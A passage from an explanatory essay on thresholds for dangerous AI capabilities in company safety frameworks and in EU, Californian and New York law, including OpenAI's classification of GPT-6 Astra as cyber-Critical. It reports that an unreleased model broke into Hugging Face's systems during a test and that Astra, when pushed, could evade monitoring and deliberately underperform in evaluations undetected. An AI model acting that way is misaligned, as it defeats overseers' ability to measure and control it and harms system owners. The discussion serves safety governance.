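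OpenAI and Microsoft could have agreed on a list of criteria more easily in 2019, when neither company could predict how a future model would score. But a list written that early might have become outdated. For example, if they had chosen criteria like those in the 2020 Metaculus question, Microsoft's rights to language models would have depended on whether a robot could assemble a model car.

A checklist would also have done little to serve the clause's purpose. If the clause was meant to repay investors, a date and a maximum payment would do that directly, whatever the models can do. If it was meant to keep one company from controlling a dangerously powerful technology, the parties needed to specify what kind of power worried them.

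Explicit criteria would have helped the pledge in OpenAI's charter more than a fixed date, which cannot show when a race has become dangerous. OpenAI could have listed the abilities that would count as being close to AGI and named an outside group to judge them. It would still have needed a way to decide whether a rival was "value-aligned", and a reason to keep the promise even if that meant giving up the lead.

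## Thresholds in company safety frameworks and in law

OpenAI's charter never listed the abilities that would count as being close to AGI, but AI companies have listed abilities that would signal particular dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) each describe abilities that could help cause a catastrophe and what the company will do once a model has them. None of the three uses AGI as a trigger, and neither do the main laws on advanced AI in the European Union, California and New York. Those laws rely mostly on computing power and company revenue.

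### How a company defines one dangerous ability

OpenAI first decides which dangers to track, and a danger must meet all five of its criteria. There must be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the ability involved. The harm must be severe, with thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that people could not have caused it with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.

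OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds in each area it covers. An ability is High if it makes an existing danger significantly worse, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with a High ability, and while it is still developing a model with a Critical one.

These are examples of the higher thresholds at the three companies:

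| Company | Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Let a well-funded team do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, on a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
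| Google DeepMind | Cyber uplift level 1 | Help enough with high-impact cyber attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

All three describe what someone could do with the model, so a benchmark score alone can't establish whether a model meets them. Google DeepMind's wording is the loosest, because experts who agreed on everything a model did in testing could still disagree about whether it had helped "enough".

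OpenAI runs automated tests and decides in advance which scores suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. It can then order a "deep dive", such as an expert's attempt to get dangerous help from the model or a laboratory study. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses, because an attacker might find a way around refusals. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since better software could later make the same model more capable.

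Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If staff conclude that the model is still far from that level, they may move the alert threshold. In April 2026 the company added lower "tracked" levels for significant but not severe harm. It acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

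The companies make the final decisions themselves. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, executives accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies' models already pose. Google DeepMind refers only to "the appropriate governance function". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgment.

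Outsiders have a limited role. Anthropic must get an external review if the Trust asks for one, or if a model can automate AI research and the public version of its risk report leaves out important information. OpenAI may consult independent experts but usually doesn't have to. Applying the governance audit in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* to all three frameworks would show that, in each, the company that built the model writes the threshold, certifies the result and may revise the rule.

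The consequences of crossing a threshold can also depend on competitors. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Anthropic used to commit to making its own models acceptably safe whatever others did. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because a company that paused alone might leave the least careful developers to set the pace. That concern is reasonable, but acting on it makes the thresholds weaker commitments.

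### How OpenAI classified Astra

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this rating, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It began monitoring Astra's reasoning and actions whenever the model worked as an agent, restricted its access to networks and tools, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

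Astra's possible rating was only one reason for the delay. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models.

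OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final rating:

1. **A public benchmark.** Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks.
2. **A fresh benchmark.** OpenAI worried that Astra had seen some of those flaws in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. They were all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two flaws that nobody had reported before.
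3. **Expert assessment.** Experts set Astra to work on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. It found unknown flaws in both. In the browser it combined them to run commands on the computer underneath, and in the operating system it went from an ordinary account to full control.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its evidence is strong, but the conclusion still required judgment, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and flaws "of all severity levels", while the published examples cover a browser, its JavaScript engine and an operating system. Given this doubt, OpenAI chose the more cautious conclusion.

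OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published at the launch on 3 September, lists the resulting safeguards, which include stricter isolation, encryption of stored copies of the model, and an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it. OpenAI also monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use it with tools. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. When people tried to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI uses separate filters to catch requests that Astra doesn't refuse.

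Greg Brockman's remarks about AGI on the same day did not trigger any safeguards. The safety overview doesn't mention AGI and attributes the extra protections to the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise attributes the safeguards for internal use to Astra's cyber abilities and its capacity to act autonomously. OpenAI's framework would have required the same protections without Brockman's remarks. It would have required fewer during development if OpenAI had rated Astra only High, even if everyone had agreed that Astra was AGI.

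However, the framework was not ready for a Critical model. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it would "halt further development" if a model reached this level before the company had specified suitable safeguards and security standards. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet determined those safeguards. In August the company wrote new requirements, paused the work that failed them and let other work continue. One defense is that the remaining work met standards OpenAI had specified by then. A stricter reading is that all development of Astra should have stopped until the Critical standard was complete. Nobody outside the company had the authority to choose between these readings.

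OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August it was still rewriting the document, whose thresholds mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outsiders could not be sure who was doing the assessments. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denies this (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

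### Anthropic's judgement on biological weapons

Anthropic has had to decide several times whether a model falls just short of a threshold. Its lower biology threshold, CB-1, covers helping people with basic technical training make known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, shown in the table above, covers novel weapons.

Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, the higher threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty", and in November 2026 judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed commentaries on new models, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

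His doubt is well founded, because nobody can test CB-2 by having a team build a new weapon. Evaluators have to test parts of the work and infer the rest. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, had appeared in May with an earlier model. Evaluators can prepare harder tests if they see models approaching the threshold gradually. But a model that improves suddenly may get full marks on every automated test while the human studies are still running, and those scores would not show how far past the threshold it was.

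Anthropic (2026) also revised the threshold's definition in May to fit the danger it had in mind more closely. This may well have improved the definition, but verdicts from before and after the change are based on slightly different criteria, as diagnoses were when clinicians moved the IQ cut-off for intellectual disability.

OpenAI and Anthropic handled doubt differently. OpenAI treated "cannot rule out" as a reason to act as if Astra might be Critical. Anthropic was unsure about Mythos 5 and kept the negative verdict, but still took precautions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, it released the related Fable 5 to the public with almost all biology questions blocked. This made the verdict matter less to ordinary users, but it also blocked harmless questions from biologists.

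Anthropic did something similar for AI research. In February it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Tying a precaution to a condition that is easier to judge makes sense when nobody can tell with confidence whether a model has crossed a threshold.

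### Computing power and revenue

Legislators have preferred thresholds based on quantities that companies can count. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, this class includes models with "high-impact capabilities", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

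Engineers often estimate this figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is above the threshold, although users might not notice any difference.

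A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition, or of learning that it will. It may argue that its model is an exception. Unless the model is an exception, the company must evaluate it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Constantin notes that the Commission itself can evaluate a model only once it is on the market. OpenAI, by contrast, is supposed to apply protections during development if it rates a model Critical.

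California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the European figure, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue figure for its duties to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

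Legislators use revenue thresholds to spare small companies the cost of compliance. This is a reasonable aim, but revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a model is, and a start-up with little income can train a very capable model with investors' money. The computing threshold at least concerns the model. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies that meet both thresholds, so they don't apply to a rich retailer that trains no large models.

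These numbers don't replace capability thresholds. A large developer that meets both of California's conditions must publish the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law therefore uses two easy-to-check numbers to decide who must do the difficult assessment. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of those practices.

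### Lists of criteria in law

The EU did not want to miss a dangerous model that used little computing power. The Commission can therefore designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of scientists. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven things for it to consider:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
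- the computing power used in training
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the law presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users.

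This list resembles a diagnostic checklist, but it doesn't set how many criteria a model must meet, as a rule like "five of nine" would. The Commission considers the criteria together and decides whether the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It could designate a small model trained on genetic data even if training used too few operations to cross the threshold. But a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies, and two officials could weigh the same facts differently. A designated company can ask for a reassessment after six months.

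The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, outlawing both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the US Congress in September 2026, and it has not become law. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that people already use.

Supporters can answer that a ban has to apply before superintelligence exists, since it may be too late to enforce one afterwards. This is a good reason to include precursors, but not every weak version of them. Many abilities that a superintelligence would need already exist to some degree in ordinary products, so the bill's effect depends on how much of each trait a system must have to break the law. Wrongly applying the bill to a company would also be far more serious than wrongly applying SB 53, which would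 require the company to publish some documents. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That would reduce false alarms, though somebody would still have to decide when a human researcher's contribution had become too small to count.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, proposes graded duties in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He treats the letters of AGI as three separate traits, autonomy, generality and intelligence, and counts how many a system has to a strong degree:

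| Strong traits | What the developer would have to do |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing special |
| One | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Register training, and make a safety case with independent audits before release |
| All three | Get a safety plan approved before training, and guarantee that the risk stays within set limits before release |
| All three, and computing power above a cap | Prohibited until countries agree to raise the cap |

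A self-driving car is strong in autonomy, GPT-4 in generality, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in intelligence. GPT-6 Astra is strong in all three. It can operate a computer by itself, works in many fields and does expert mathematics, so it would probably have needed approval before training. Aguirre suggests a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second in use.

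Under the proposal, legal duties increase with each trait, which gives a version of AGI a clear legal function without relying on a single declaration. But regulators would still need a test for "strong". The proposal also counts every trait equally, so a narrow program that autonomously broke into computers and did nothing else would have at most two strong traits and would face lighter rules than a harmless general assistant with all three.

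### What each design gets wrong

The best design depends partly on which mistakes a rule-maker most wants to avoid.

| Design | Missed cases | False alarms | Ways to game it | Delay | Cost of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Small, dangerous models | Large, harmless models | Stay just below the line, or train a small model on a large one's answers | None, since developers can estimate it before training | Low |
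| Revenue | Young companies | Large companies with safe models | Postpone income | Up to a year | Very low |
| Company capability threshold | Abilities the tests fail to bring out | Few, if experts confirm the result | Interpret vague words favourably | Weeks or months | High |
| Regulator's list of criteria | Models the regulator never examines | Depends on the officials | Harder, without a fixed line | Months | High |
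| Banned or counted traits | Narrow dangers outside the list | Many, if weak versions count | Argue that a trait isn't strong enough | Depends on the tests | High |

Capability thresholds are unusual in that the model being tested may game them. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without detection. These were adversarial test conditions, so the result is not evidence that Astra hid its abilities in ordinary assessments. However, a low score from a very capable model is weaker evidence than a high one. OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming the highest ability consistent with the evidence.

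Delay matters most when progress is fast. OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves AI can be met in two ways. The first is a research agent better than any human scientist. The second is progress at five times the 2024 rate, for instance a new generation of models every four weeks, sustained for several months. The second is easier to observe, but OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator, and after three months at that rate the company would already have three new generations. A company that wanted safeguards in place in time would have to rely on the first.

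False alarms also cause problems after a capability is declared. OpenAI warned Astra's users that its monitors might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A threshold that leads to blanket restrictions therefore needs better evidence than one that leads only to further tests.

### A cheap number, then a closer look

Several of these rules work in two stages. Models are first selected for examination using an easily measured number, and people then judge them by several criteria. OpenAI uses automated scores to decide when to order a deep dive, and Google DeepMind uses alert thresholds. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is risky but lets the company argue otherwise. Under a similar U.S. Supreme Court rule, an IQ score near 70 leads courts to consider further evidence.

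Suppose regulators face 200 new models a year, of which ten are dangerous. A full review gives the right answer 95% of the time. The regulators could review every model, or only those above a cut-off in computing power. A high cut-off catches 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones, while a lower cut-off catches 99% and 30%. If errors at the two stages are independent, they could expect these results:

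| Method | Full reviews | Dangerous models found | Harmless models wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 200 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| High cut-off, then review | 28 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Lower cut-off, then review | 67 | 9.4 | 2.9 |

Using the lower cut-off finds almost as many dangerous models as reviewing every model, with a third of the work and fewer than a third of the mistaken restrictions. The high cut-off saves more work, but one dangerous model in ten never gets a review, so the second stage cannot catch it. Rule-makers can set the first cut-off low because crossing it only leads to a closer look.

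Laws that set a computing threshold need another way to cover dangerous models below it, as the EU has with Annex XIII. As developers learn to get the same ability from less computing power, a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of these models. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold without a new act of parliament. In California, SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the agency can only recommend changes to legislators.
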